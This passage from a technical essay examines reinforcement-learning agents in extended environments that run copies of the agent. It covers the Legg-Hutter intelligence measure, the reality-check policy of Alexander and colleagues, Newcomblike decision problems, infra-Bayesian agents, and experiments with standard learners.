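where the sum covers all computable ordinary environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 20 has a weight of about one in a million.

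There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they want to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because K is not computable, but people still use it as a theoretical reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) bases its account of levels of general intelligence on the measure.

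Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional". If an enormous look-up table performed well across many environments, they would count it as intelligent. They also think including efficiency in the definition would be superfluous or wrong, so they would presumably not want a measure of intelligence to reward programs just for being fast.

Υ depends on only part of the function π. Traditionally equivalent policies behave identically in every ordinary environment, so their outputs on impossible histories do not affect the score.

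### Extending the measure

Alexander and colleagues define Υ_ext(π) by the same formula, but sum over well-behaved computable extended environments. An extended environment is well-behaved if every computable agent's total reward in it exists and lies between −1 and 1. Reverse History isn't well-behaved, because its rewards never shrink, but discounting later rewards would fix this.

The definition applies only to computable agents, so that the environment can receive a program as input. It also requires the environment to respond identically to all programs that compute the same policy, so Υ_ext gives any two such programs the same score. This requirement excludes environments that measure running time, and it excludes the learning-rate environment even with discounting.

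The sum can give π₁ and π₂ different scores because it includes the environment that runs them on t. But differences in other terms could cancel out the difference in that one. Alexander and colleagues therefore claim only that some equivalent policies have different scores for some choice of reference machine. They prove this by choosing a machine that gives this environment almost all the weight.

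For example, suppose the one-bit program 0 describes this environment and every other program begins with ten 1s. The environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have at most 1/1,024. The totals of two agents in any one environment differ by at most 2, so

Υ_ext(π₁) − Υ_ext(π₂) ≥ 1/2 − 2/1,024 ≈ 0.498.

If the program 0 described the environment with the reversed reward rule instead, π₂ would score higher than π₁ by at least the same amount. So the reality check of π₂ can score higher or lower than π₂, depending on the machine.

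On some reference machines, π₁ and π₂ would score the same. An environment's mirror image reverses the sign of every reward, both in the percepts the agent receives and in the histories on which the environment runs it. This doesn't change what either policy does, since π₁ ignores rewards and t contains only zeros. Each policy's total reward in the mirror image is therefore the negative of its total in the original. If every environment had the same complexity as its mirror image, all the terms would cancel and both policies would score 0. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander and colleagues suggest that symmetry conditions on the original measure may be desirable properties of a reference machine, but there is no agreed natural choice of machine.

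The proof doesn't establish the earlier suggestion that an agent has to consider its behaviour in impossible situations to do well across many extended environments. That suggestion assumes a reasonable reference machine. As Alexander and colleagues acknowledge, the proof uses an unreasonable one, and neither of its policies involves any deliberation.

Legg and Hutter's original measure, Υ, also depends heavily on the machine. Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some machine makes its score almost the highest possible. But no machine makes Υ give traditionally equivalent policies different scores. With Υ_ext, for any two different computable policies, some machine gives them different scores by putting most of the weight on an environment that tests a history on which they disagree.

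## Predictors that ask only about possible histories

An environment that runs the agent only on possible histories responds to π and π_RC in the same way. The predictors in several well-known decision problems are of this kind, because they predict what the agent would do if it saw something else, and the reality check checks only the agent's past actions, not its observations.

Suppose a predictor takes the genuine record h = x₁y₁…xₙ and replaces the latest percept, xₙ, with some other percept, producing h′. A history is possible for π if each recorded action yᵢ equals π(hᵢ) for i < n. These equalities hold for h because h is genuine, and they still hold for h′ because none of the shorter histories hᵢ contains xₙ. Therefore h′ is possible, however strange the new percept is, and π_RC(h′) = π(h′).

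Replacing an earlier percept can make a record impossible. For example, the lamp agent can produce the record (off, 0) S (on, 1). If a predictor changes the first percept to (on, 1) but keeps the action S, the agent could not have produced the new record, because its policy is to wait when the lamp is on. The predictor can avoid this by letting the agent choose again after the changed percept.

### Newcomb's problem

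The predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent on a single percept, the sight of the two boxes. A history of one percept is possible for every policy, so π and π_RC give the predictor the same answer. They also take the same boxes and therefore get the same amount of money.

In the 2021 version of their paper, Alexander and colleagues wrote a repeated form of the problem as a short program that keeps a copy of the agent. On each turn, the program checks which boxes the copy would take, fills the closed box accordingly, lets the real agent choose, and trains the copy on the result. The copy has always had the same training as the agent, so the prediction is based on the agent's actual history. An agent that always takes one box gets 1,000,000 per turn, and one that always takes both gets 1,000.

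When Alexander and colleagues ran standard learning agents in this environment, the agents quickly learned to take only the closed box. If the agent's class is semi-deterministic, the copy makes the same choice as the agent even when the agent is exploring, so the prediction is never wrong and the agent never receives 1,001,000 or nothing. The agent can't distinguish the environment from an ordinary machine where one lever gives 1,000,000 and the other gives 1,000. Alexander and colleagues don't claim to have solved the original paradox, which depends on what the player knows, and they point out that a reinforcement-learning agent doesn't formally know anything.

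### Transparent boxes and counterfactual mugging

In another version of the problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million if the agent, on seeing the million, would take only that box. A policy must therefore specify what the agent does if it sees the million and what it does if it sees that box empty.

| If the million is there | If it is missing | What the agent sees | Payoff |
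|---|---|---|---|
| take one | take one | the million | 1,000,000 |
| take one | take both | the million | 1,000,000 |
| take both | take one | an empty box | 0 |
| take both | take both | an empty box | 1,000 |

An agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it, so the predictor is asking about a situation this agent will never be in. But that history is still possible for the agent, because it consists of a single percept and no actions. The reality check therefore doesn't change the answer.

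In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin and tells the agent the result. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. To check this, the predictor runs the agent on the percept "tails", which is again a history with no actions. An agent that would pay averages (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950, and one that would refuse gets nothing. If the game lasts many rounds, on heads the predictor can take the real history and change only the latest coin toss. This gives a history like h′, so π and π_RC still do equally well.

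The reality check would matter in a variant of Newcomb's problem where the predictor fills the closed box only if the agent, having taken both boxes, would give the thousand dollars back on request. For an agent that takes one box, that history is impossible. The check would therefore make the agent repeat "take one box" instead of answering the request, and the agent might lose the million as a result.

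### Tempting Button

Alexander and colleagues designed an environment called Tempting Button, where rewards depend more on what the agent would do than on what it does. On each turn, a button appears with probability 25%. If it appears, the agent gets 1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. If it doesn't, the agent's action makes no difference, and the environment runs the agent on the same record with a button added to the latest observation. The agent then gets −1 if it would push the button and 1 if it would not.

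An agent that pushes every button averages 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5 per turn. An agent that never pushes averages 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 1 = 0.5. More generally, if an agent pushes buttons, real or hypothetical, a fraction p of the time, its average is

0.25(2p − 1) + 0.75(1 − 2p) = 0.5 − p.

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learners for 100,000 steps each, with five random seeds. The Q-learner keeps a table of the expected reward for each action after each observation. DQN replaces the table with a neural network. A2C and PPO train a network that outputs action probabilities directly. The last column below, which is not from the paper, gives the value of p that would produce each score.

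| Learner | Average reward per turn | Implied share of buttons pushed |
|---|---|---|
| Q | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | 99.8% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to push would average 0, so all four did worse than chance. They correctly learned that pushing a button gives 2 more reward than leaving it alone, and pushing has no bad consequences on that turn or later. They lose reward on the turns without a button, where the agent's actions don't affect its reward, so a learner that compares actions has nothing to learn from.

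The reality check can't help in Tempting Button. The environment changes only the latest observation, so every history it tests is possible, and π_RC would push the button exactly when π would. With the same random numbers, each of the four learners would get the same score with the reality check as without it. Alexander and colleagues don't include Tempting Button in their list of environments where they expect the check to be useful.

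### Newcomblike decision processes

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a general definition of problems like these. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action. In a Newcomblike decision process, they can also depend directly on the agent's policy, which here gives the probability of each action in each state. In one example, other drivers know that a certain type of self-driving car is always cautious, so they may cut it off more often, even though any one car might do well by being cautious on a particular day.

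Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state. Let p be the probability that the policy takes one box. The closed box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty, and the other box contains 5. Taking one box is then worth 10p on average, and taking both is worth 10p + 5. The policy as a whole is worth

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

For any fixed policy, taking both boxes is better by 5. But the best policy is p = 1, which always takes one box.

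Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Their main result uses ratifiability, an idea from philosophical decision theory. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward of those available, given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that if a learner's policy converges, the limit must be strongly ratifiable in the states the learner visits infinitely often. The proof assumes that the learner eventually almost always picks the action it rates highest, and that its estimates become accurate. If some action were better than the ones the policy takes, the learner would eventually rate it higher and switch to it.

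In their Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns 5, while always taking one box earns 10. So these learners can't converge to the best policy, although the learners Alexander and colleagues tested quickly learned to take one box. The results differ because the two predictors treat exploration differently. The predictor Bell and colleagues describe has access to the agent's probabilities but not its next action. If an agent takes one box 98% of the time, the closed box is full 98% of the time, whichever action the agent takes on that turn. Taking one box then averages 9.8 and taking both averages 14.8, so the agent learns to take both. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor forecasts the action itself, and the agent can't randomize in a way the predictor fails to anticipate, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process.

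A policy meets a weaker condition, weak ratifiability, if all the actions it takes are equally good, given the policy. The condition doesn't cover actions the policy never takes, so every deterministic policy qualifies, including the policy of taking one box. Learners that don't explore forever can get stuck at such a policy. To rule this out, a learner needs accurate values for actions that its final policy excludes.

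A strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever the probabilities and rewards depend continuously on the policy, but a learner may not converge to it. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent chooses between two cities and gets 10 if Death goes to the other one and 0 otherwise. Death chooses each city with the same probability as the agent. If the agent goes to Damascus with probability p, its average reward is 20p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, the only strongly ratifiable policy. But a learner that picks the action it rates highest almost all the time never gives the two cities equal probability, so it cannot converge to any policy.

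Learners that choose at random, favoring actions with higher estimates, can do better. In simulations of a similar problem, they reliably found the best mixture as long as their randomness faded slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which these learners provably fail to converge.

### Whether their definition stays within possible histories

Alexander and colleagues describe Newcomblike decision processes as environments that can ask about alternative histories that differ from the true one only in the latest observation. If that description is right, the check never makes a difference in these environments. But Bell and colleagues' definition refers to states and policies and doesn't mention histories, so the description needs an argument.

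At any point in a run, a learner's current policy is what it would do in each state, given what it has learned so far. To find its action in state s, we can run the learner on its genuine record with the latest observation replaced by s. The resulting history is like h′, so it is possible for the learner. The learner and its reality check therefore have the same current policy at every step, and the process responds to both in the same way. This holds even if the learner could never reach s, because the definition of a possible history puts no condition on percepts.

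The argument fails if we treat whole histories as states, which is a common way to fit problems with memory into this framework. The impossible history t that separated π₁ from π₂ would then be a state, and the definition would allow a reward that depends on what the policy does there. Each problem that Bell and colleagues analyze instead has only one state, so a deterministic policy always takes the same action and is already its own reality check.

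### Choosing a whole policy

Tempting Button and Newcomb's problem both penalize agents that choose one action at a time. An agent using updateless decision theory instead chooses a whole policy for its total effect, including the effect of what it would do in situations that don't arise. It finds the policy that had the highest expected reward before it saw anything, then follows that policy whatever it sees. In an extended environment μ that the agent knows, this means choosing π to maximize V(π, μ).

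This gives the best result in each of the problems above. The agent takes only the closed box, leaves the thousand dollars when it can see the million, pays the $100 on tails, and never pushes the button.

Paying on tails is the hardest of these to accept because the agent already knows how the coin landed and gains nothing by paying. But only an agent that would pay on tails receives $10,000 on heads. An agent that reconsiders after seeing tails would have wished, before the toss, that it would not reconsider. This is reflective inconsistency in Yudkowsky's sense, and the reality check doesn't detect it.

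Choosing a policy also sets the agent's actions on impossible histories. In the environment that tests the agent on t, an updateless agent would choose a policy that outputs a on t, because that earns the reward. The reality check instead outputs the agent's first action on t, which earns the reward only if that action happens to be a.

When an environment asks only about possible histories, equivalent policies earn the same, so the agent can compare just one policy from each equivalence class. At the lamp machine, over histories of one or two percepts, this reduces the number of policies to compare from about 69 billion to about a million.

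The difficulty is that the agent has to know or learn how the environment depends on its policy. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work on learners that assign values directly to policies instead of actions and converge to the best policy they consider. They also mention methods that learn to predict a policy's expected reward from the policy itself. This avoids the problem in principle, but they say it remains to be seen how practical it is.

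### Pseudocausality

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory that aims to make learning possible in such environments. AXRP (2021), a podcast that interviewed Kosoy, introduces it as a change to Bayesian decision theory for cases where the true environment may lie outside everything the agent can consider, and for cases where the environment can simulate what the agent will do later and treat the agent better or worse now as a result.

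The theory covers only extended environments that are pseudocausal, meaning that what happens under a policy cannot depend on the policy's decisions in situations that have probability zero under it. The argument for this restriction is that a real agent is never certain which problem it faces, so if it sees something that its account of the problem rules out, it should conclude that the account is wrong.

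This resembles the distinction between possible and impossible histories, but a situation can have probability zero because of its percepts as well as its actions. The following comparison is not from Kosoy and Appel.

| Problem | Situation the environment asks about | Can it have probability zero? | Pseudocausal? | Same result for π and π_RC? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | seeing the boxes | no | yes | yes |
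| Counterfactual mugging | seeing tails | no | yes | yes |
| Transparent boxes | seeing the million | yes, if the agent would take both | no | yes |
| The test on t | having taken action b | yes, if the agent never starts with b | no | no |

Every pseudocausal problem gives π and π_RC the same result. The two policies differ only on histories that are impossible for π, which have probability zero when the agent follows π. The converse is false, as the third row shows, because transparent boxes are not pseudocausal but still give both policies the same result. The check also makes no difference in Tempting Button, whether the buttons appear at random or in a fixed sequence. The problem is pseudocausal only in the random case, because with a fixed sequence some of the hypothetical buttons could never have appeared.

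Transparent boxes cause trouble for an infra-Bayesian agent, and a simplified account of its reasoning shows why. The agent does not know what the predictor forecast. It judges each policy by the worst outcome over all forecasts except those that its own behavior would contradict.

In the original Newcomb's problem, a policy of taking one box contradicts the forecast "both". Only the forecast "one" is possible, so the policy is worth 1,000,000. By the same reasoning, a policy of taking both boxes is worth 1,000, so the agent takes one box.

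Now suppose the boxes are transparent, and consider the policy "take one if the million is there, otherwise take both". If the forecast is that the agent would take both on seeing the million, the box is empty. The agent never sees the million, so it can't contradict the forecast, and it ends up with 1,000. This worst case is no better than that of always taking both, so the agent has no reason to prefer either policy.

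Adding a little noise fixes this. If the predictor sometimes puts in the million regardless of its forecast, every agent has some chance of seeing the million, and the problem is pseudocausal. An infra-Bayesian agent that faces the noisy version enough times comes to prefer taking one box.

### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presents its agent as the first working one of this kind. The agent handles problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. Its beliefs are a set of evaluators, each with a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. An evaluator assigns a reward function f the value λE[f] + b, where E is the average under μ. The offset records value from possibilities that the agent's observations have ruled out, so that its later judgments stay consistent with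 its original plan. At each step the agent finds the lowest value that any evaluator gives each policy in a list, some of them random, and follows the policy whose lowest value is highest.

In the Newcomb experiment, the open box contains 1 and the closed box contains 10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), where p is the probability that the agent takes one box. The expected reward is therefore

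10[p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

The coefficient of p is positive when α is above 0.55, so the agent should always take one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. In the simulations, the agent chose the best policy at each accuracy.

This shows that the program works but provides little evidence about learning. The agent received the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. Any method that compared whole policies by their expected reward would have made the same choices.

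The other experiments test, without predictors, how the agent handles Knightian uncertainty, where it has no basis for assigning probabilities. In one, each of two arms gives a reward of 1 with a probability that can change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme case. According to the paper, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

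In another experiment, one arm gives a reward more often than the other, but in "risky" worlds that arm sometimes reduces the agent's reward by 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability of being in a risky world, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign that a probability. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses by not following the best policy for the world it is in. The table shows the results for agents that always choose the action they rate highest.

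| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to about 100 times as much regret as the Bayesian agent had. None of these experiments required the agent to learn that an environment depends on its policy, so whether it can is still an open question.

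### Showing the agent what it would do

To help an agent in an environment that runs it, Alexander and Pedersen instead propose telling the agent the result. In their computer game, characters learn to ignore "pseudo-visible" players and lose q points for reacting to one. The penalty is meant to compete with other incentives. A guard might ignore such a player until the player gets close to the treasure, then react because it judges that losing the treasure would be worse than the penalty.

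The environment draws each scene before adding the player, so it can easily run the character on the scene without the player. This changes only the latest observation, so the history is possible and the reality check would make no difference.

For any agent A, Alexander and Pedersen define an agent, SelfRefl(A), that contains a copy of A. When an observation shows a pseudo-visible player, SelfRefl(A) does the following.

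1. It erases the player from the observation and attaches the label −1, which means that there is no pseudo-visible player.
2. It finds the action a that the inner copy of A would take on this erased observation.
3. It attaches a to the original observation and lets the inner copy choose an action based on both.

Other observations get the label −1. The inner copy also trains on labeled observations, so it can learn how the label relates to the penalty.

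Alexander and Pedersen prove that the label could equally well come from the environment. Let μ be the training environment with the penalty, and let μ′ be the same environment except that it attaches the labels itself. Then SelfRefl(A) in μ and A in μ′ produce the same actions and rewards. They call the proof a simple induction and don't write it out, but it goes roughly as follows.

- *Start.* Both environments begin with the same scene. The label is the action of an untrained copy of A on the same erased observation, so it is the same in both. A therefore receives the same input and takes the same action.
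- *Reward.* Assume the two runs agree so far. Both environments compare the latest action with what the agent would have done without the player. For SelfRefl(A), that is the inner copy's action on the erased observation labeled −1, which is also what μ′ uses. So the penalty is the same, and so is the rest of the reward.
- *Next step.* The next scene depends on the same earlier actions, so it is the same in both. The two copies of A have had the same training, so they produce the same label and the same next action.

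The last step requires both labels to come from A at the same stage of its training. In Alexander and Pedersen's code, SelfRefl(A) recomputes the label each time it acts, after its latest training update. If μ′ attached the label before that update, the two labels could differ.

Alexander and Pedersen give an informal argument for expecting SelfRefl(A) to do better than A. Suppose the labels were random actions and the character lost q points whenever it failed to copy one. A good learner should be able to solve this ordinary problem, and labels that come from the agent's own policy should be no harder to learn from than random ones. They didn't test their expectation in an experiment, and they say they don't know how to state it as a theorem.

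The construction suits pseudo-visibility well because the penalty depends on the action the character actually takes, so once the character can see the label, it can avoid the penalty by copying the label. In Tempting Button, by contrast, if we labeled each buttonless room with what the agent would do if there were a button, the agent could learn to predict its reward there but still couldn't change it by acting differently. When a button did appear, pushing it would still earn the agent 2 more reward than leaving it alone, so a learner that compares actions one at a time would presumably keep pushing.

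## Does the check raise reward? The argument and the experiments

SelfRefl(A) shows a learner what it would have done in a different situation. The reality check adds no information and only changes what the learner would do on impossible histories. Alexander and colleagues still expect the check to raise the reward of many learners in environments that run them on such histories.

### Freezing makes rewards easier to predict

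Suppose an agent's rewards depend on what a copy of it does on impossible histories. If the agent is an ordinary learner, the copy's actions may keep changing as the histories get longer. The agent can't see the copy, so its rewards seem erratic. With the reality check, the copy repeats one action, which makes the rewards easier to predict. The agent's own history is genuine, so it still learns as π would, and a good learner should be able to take advantage of the more predictable rewards.

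In October 2021, Alexander and colleagues conjectured that for most "good classic agents", π_RC does better than π on average across all extended environments, given a suitable weighting. A good classic agent is designed to do well in ordinary environments, with no attempt to prepare it for extended ones. The conjecture is limited to "most" such agents because some might already do well in extended environments by accident.

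In the July 2022 version, Alexander and colleagues consider an agent that is intelligent but not self-reflective, in an environment that responds to what the agent would do in hypothetical situations that may be impossible for it. They predict, without mentioning an average, that π_RC is likely to do better than π in any such environment. Both conjectures are informal, and a single counterexample wouldn't refute either, because one is about most agents and the other is about what is likely.

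Predictable rewards are not always higher, though. The environment that runs the agent once on the history t and never gives another reward is perfectly predictable after the first percept, but the agent gains nothing by predicting it. The argument works only if the agent's own actions still affect its reward after the copy has frozen.

### Ignore Rewards

Alexander and colleagues' main example is an environment called Ignore Rewards. It always shows the same observation, and the first reward is 0. After each action, the environment takes the genuine record, changes every reward in it to 0, and runs the agent on the result. The next reward is 1 if this run produces the action the agent really took, and −1 otherwise. Alexander and colleagues find this almost paradoxical, because an agent that noticed the pattern would be ignoring rewards in order to get them. The definition is unambiguous,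 since it only compares two actions.

This example, which is not from the paper, uses a policy π with two actions, a and b. The policy starts with a, repeats its last action after a reward of 1, and switches to the other action after any other reward. In the table, "Copy" is the action the agent gives on the record with zero rewards.

| Step | Action of π | Copy | Reward | Action of π_RC | Copy | Reward |
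|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | 1 | a | a | 1 |
| 2 | a | b | −1 | a | b | −1 |
| 3 | b | b | 1 | b | a | −1 |
| 4 | b | a | −1 | a | a | 1 |
| 5 | a | a | 1 | a | a | 1 |
| 6 | a | b | −1 | a | a | 1 |

Without the check, the copy is shown only rewards of 0, so it always switches. The real agent switches only after a −1, so its rewards alternate between 1 and −1 forever. With the check, the first two steps are the same. At step 3 the record contains a second action a, which actually followed a reward of 1 but follows a reward of 0 in the record. The policy would have switched to b after a 0, so the record is impossible and the copy chooses a from then on. The real agent gets −1 again at step 3, switches back to a, and gets 1 at every later step. After ten steps, the total reward is 0 for π and 6 for π_RC.

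The check doesn't help the same policy if we reverse the sign of every reward, so that the agent gets −1 for matching the copy. The agent starts with a, matches, gets −1 and switches. The copy also switches, because it switches after a 0. The two match again, and this continues forever. The record with zero rewards now contains exactly the actions π would have taken, so it is possible and the copy never freezes. Both π and π_RC get −1 at every step.

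The check can also lower reward in Ignore Rewards. Suppose a policy starts with a. At the second step it gives b if the last reward was 1 and a otherwise, and from the third step on it always gives b. Without the check, its rewards are 1, −1 and then 1 forever. With the check, the copy always chooses a from the third step on while the real agent keeps choosing b, so every later reward is −1. After ten steps, the total is 8 without the check and −8 with it. The conjecture isn't about agents like this one, which never react to their losses, but the example shows how much the argument depends on the agent's ability to learn.

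Small changes to an environment can make the check irrelevant. The 2021 software of Alexander and colleagues includes another reading of "ignore rewards", in which the agent's action must match the one it would take at the same step if it had lived in an environment where every reward was 0. The copy chooses its own actions in that environment, so its record is one the agent could have produced, and the reality check has no effect.

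### What happens to a Q-learner

To support the conjecture, Alexander and colleagues consider a deterministic Q-learner in Ignore Rewards. They argue that because a Q-learner's behavior depends on past rewards, it will almost certainly take an action at some point that it would not have taken if all rewards had been 0. From then on, the Q-learner could not have produced the record with zero rewards, so the copy freezes. (Their printed formula applies π_RC to the genuine history here, but the argument requires the one with zero rewards, because π_RC doesn't freeze on its genuine history.) The environment now rewards the agent's first action and punishes all others, and a Q-learner should do well in such simple conditions.

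Whether that point ever comes depends on the learner. Suppose the Q-learner's estimates all start at 0, it always takes the action with the highest estimate, and it breaks ties in favor of a. The learner and the copy both choose a first, so the learner gets 1. Its estimate for a rises, and it keeps choosing a. The copy's estimates stay at 0, so the copy also keeps choosing a. The learner gets 1 at every step with or without the check, and the copy never freezes.

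Exploration can change this. Let the learning rate be 0.1 and the discount factor 0.9, as in the experiment. After the first step, the estimate for a is 0.1. Suppose the learner explores at step 2 and tries b. If the agent is semi-deterministic, the copy reads the same random numbers and also tries b, so the reward is 1. The estimate for b becomes 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.109, slightly higher than the estimate for a. At step 3 the learner therefore chooses b deliberately, while the copy, whose estimates are still all 0, chooses a. The reward is −1, and the record with zero rewards is now impossible.

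Without the check, b still earns 1 when the learner tries it at random and −1 when it chooses b deliberately, because the copy makes the same random choices. This confuses a learner that can't distinguish the two cases. With the check, b always earns −1, so the learner gets a clearer signal but earns 2 less whenever it explores b. If it explores on 10% of steps, picking each action half the time, its average reward falls by 0.1 per step. The informal argument doesn't establish which effect is larger.

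### Incentivize Learning Rate

The authors also expect the check to help in Incentivize Learning Rate, which rewards an agent for acting like a copy with half its learning rate. Here the copy receives the agent's actual record, including rewards. The copy learns more slowly and would sometimes have acted differently, so it may not have been able to produce that record. If the copy has the reality check, it freezes at the first action it would not have taken.

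The learning rate makes no difference before any training, so the agent and the copy should take the same first action. Once the copy has frozen, the environment rewards the agent's first action and punishes the others, just as Ignore Rewards does. Without the check, the agent has to act as a slower version of itself would, although it never sees that version.

### The first experiment: 25 environments

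In the 2021 paper, Alexander and colleagues tested the conjecture on the 25 extended environments in their library. They ran each agent for 100,000 steps in each environment and in its opposite, where every reward has its sign reversed. An agent that ignores its percepts gains as much in one as it loses in the other, so it can't score above 0 by luck. Every reward is 1, 0 or −1. They repeated everything with five random seeds and averaged the results.

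The experiments tested the four learners from Tempting Button and a much cruder agent called Simple. Simple takes the first action on its list that has never led to a punishment when taken after the current observation. If every action has led to one after that observation, it takes the first action on the list.

| Agent | Score without the check | Score with the check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
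| Q | 0.540 | 0.572 | +0.03 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 | +0.09 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 | +0.02 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 | +0.26 |
| Simple | 0.757 | 0.715 | −0.04 |

An agent that acts at random and one that always takes the same action both scored 0 with and without the check, as the design guarantees. The January 2022 version of the paper reports the same scores but omits the constant agent.

All four learners did better with the check, as the conjecture predicts. Random variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the gains. No standard error is above 0.007, and even A2C's gain is about three times its standard error if we treat the two scores as independent. But the standard errors don't measure how the result would change with a different set of environments.

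The average gains could also come from only a few environments. Each average covers 25 environments and their 25 opposites, and a result can change by at most 2, from −1 to 1, so a single result can move the average by up to 0.04. One environment could therefore account for all of Q's gain or all of A2C's. DQN's gain requires changes in at least three of the 50, and PPO's in at least seven. The paper's software includes a file with the results for each environment, but the paper itself gives only the averages, except for Tempting Button.

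Simple scored higher than every learner, with or without the check. Alexander and colleagues attribute this to their unsophisticated environments, which they chose for theoretical interest. For example, Simple does almost perfectly in both Ignore Rewards and its opposite without understanding why. In Ignore Rewards, Simple's copy never sees a punishment, so it always takes the first action on the list. Simple takes that action too and gets 1 at every step. In the opposite environment, Simple loses 1 at the first step, moves on to the next action, and gets 1 at every step after that.

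The authors explain Simple's result with the check by saying that an agent that can't learn much doesn't benefit from more predictable rewards. That would explain a difference of zero, but Simple's score fell by 0.042. By the same arithmetic, Simple must have done worse in at least two of the 50 environments and opposites. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, because the authors don't count Simple as a good classic agent. But it shows that the check can lower an agent's reward in environments not designed to punish freezing.

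PPO's large gain is also hard to interpret. Alexander and colleagues ran the three neural-network learners with default settings, except for the random seed and a change that lets DQN start learning immediately. They warn against concluding from the table that A2C is more self-reflective than DQN, because each name covers a family of agents and they measured only one member of each. The same caution applies to the gains. PPO scored only 0.070 without the check, so its default settings may suit these environments badly, and a better-tuned PPO might gain much less.

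One environment in the library, Crying Baby, may have triggered the check by accident. The agent decides on each turn whether to feed a baby, and gets 1 if the baby laughs and −1 if it cries. A copy of the agent plays the baby and gets rewards for being neither too hungry nor too full. The copy chooses its own actions, so its record should be possible and the check should make no difference. In the printed code, however, the baby responds to the latest feeding decision, but the environment pairs that response with the previous decision when it trains the copy. Suppose the copy laughs when the agent feeds it and cries when the agent does not. If the agent feeds it on one turn but not on the next, the code records the crying as a response to the feeding. A copy with the reality check would conclude that it could not have done this, and freeze. If the benchmark used the same code, part of the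 difference between the two columns comes from this inaccurate record, not from impossible situations.

### The second experiment: CartPole with extra joysticks

In January 2022, Alexander and colleagues announced a plan to combine their environments with established games. An agent would play an Atari game with two joysticks that have the same effect on the game, but would receive a penalty for using a different joystick from the one it would have used if all rewards had been 0. The agent would then have to master the game as well as avoid the penalty.

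By July 2022 they had done this with CartPole, a standard test in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Each action in the combined environment pairs a push with a choice of joystick. The push affects only the cart, and the extended environment checks only whether the joystick choice is right. If it is, the agent gets CartPole's own reward r. If not, it gets the lower of r − 1 and −1. CartPole gives a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays up, so during normal play the right joystick earns 1 and the wrong one earns −1.

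Alexander and colleagues built one such combination with Ignore Rewards and another with Incentivize Learning Rate. They ran DQN, PPO and the reality checks of both for 10,000 CartPole episodes in each combination, using each of ten random seeds. They report that the check significantly improved the performance of both learners in both environments. They plot the average reward per episode but don't give numerical results, so the size of the improvement is less precisely known than in the first experiment.

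CartPole makes the check easier to trigger because the copy trains on whole actions, including the pushes. In the combination with Ignore Rewards, a learner that is getting better at balancing the pole will soon push the cart in a direction that a copy without rewards would not have chosen. The copy then could not have produced the record, even if the joysticks matched every time. The frozen copy repeats its first pair of choices, so one joystick is right from then on. The task is then CartPole with one good joystick, which DQN and PPO should be able to learn.

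According to the paper, a player would apparently need self-reflection to master such a game. But any learner made to always use the first joystick would never be penalized in either combination, because its copy would always use the first joystick too. The learner would not need a reality check or any knowledge of its own behavior. This resembles Simple's success in the first experiment. CartPole is harder than the original environments, but the part of the task that is supposed to require self-reflection still has a trivial solution.

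The second experiment supports the explanation of how the check can help, because the effect also appears with neural networks in a more demanding task. It provides little evidence about the check's average effect across environments, since it used only two extended environments, both already named as places where the check should help. No results are reported for the opposites of these environments, where the learner would have to avoid the copy's joystick, or for agents like Simple.

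The July 2022 version also leaves out the scores from the 25 environments. In that version, Alexander and colleagues describe their example environments as "far too simplistic" to be good practical benchmarks, which may be why the scores are missing. The claim in the abstract also changed. In 2021 it was that the check "experimentally seems to increase self-reflection", but in the published abstract it is that the check seems to improve some standard agents' performance "in a certain type of extended environment". The evidence fits the published claim much better.

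### Environments that punish freezing

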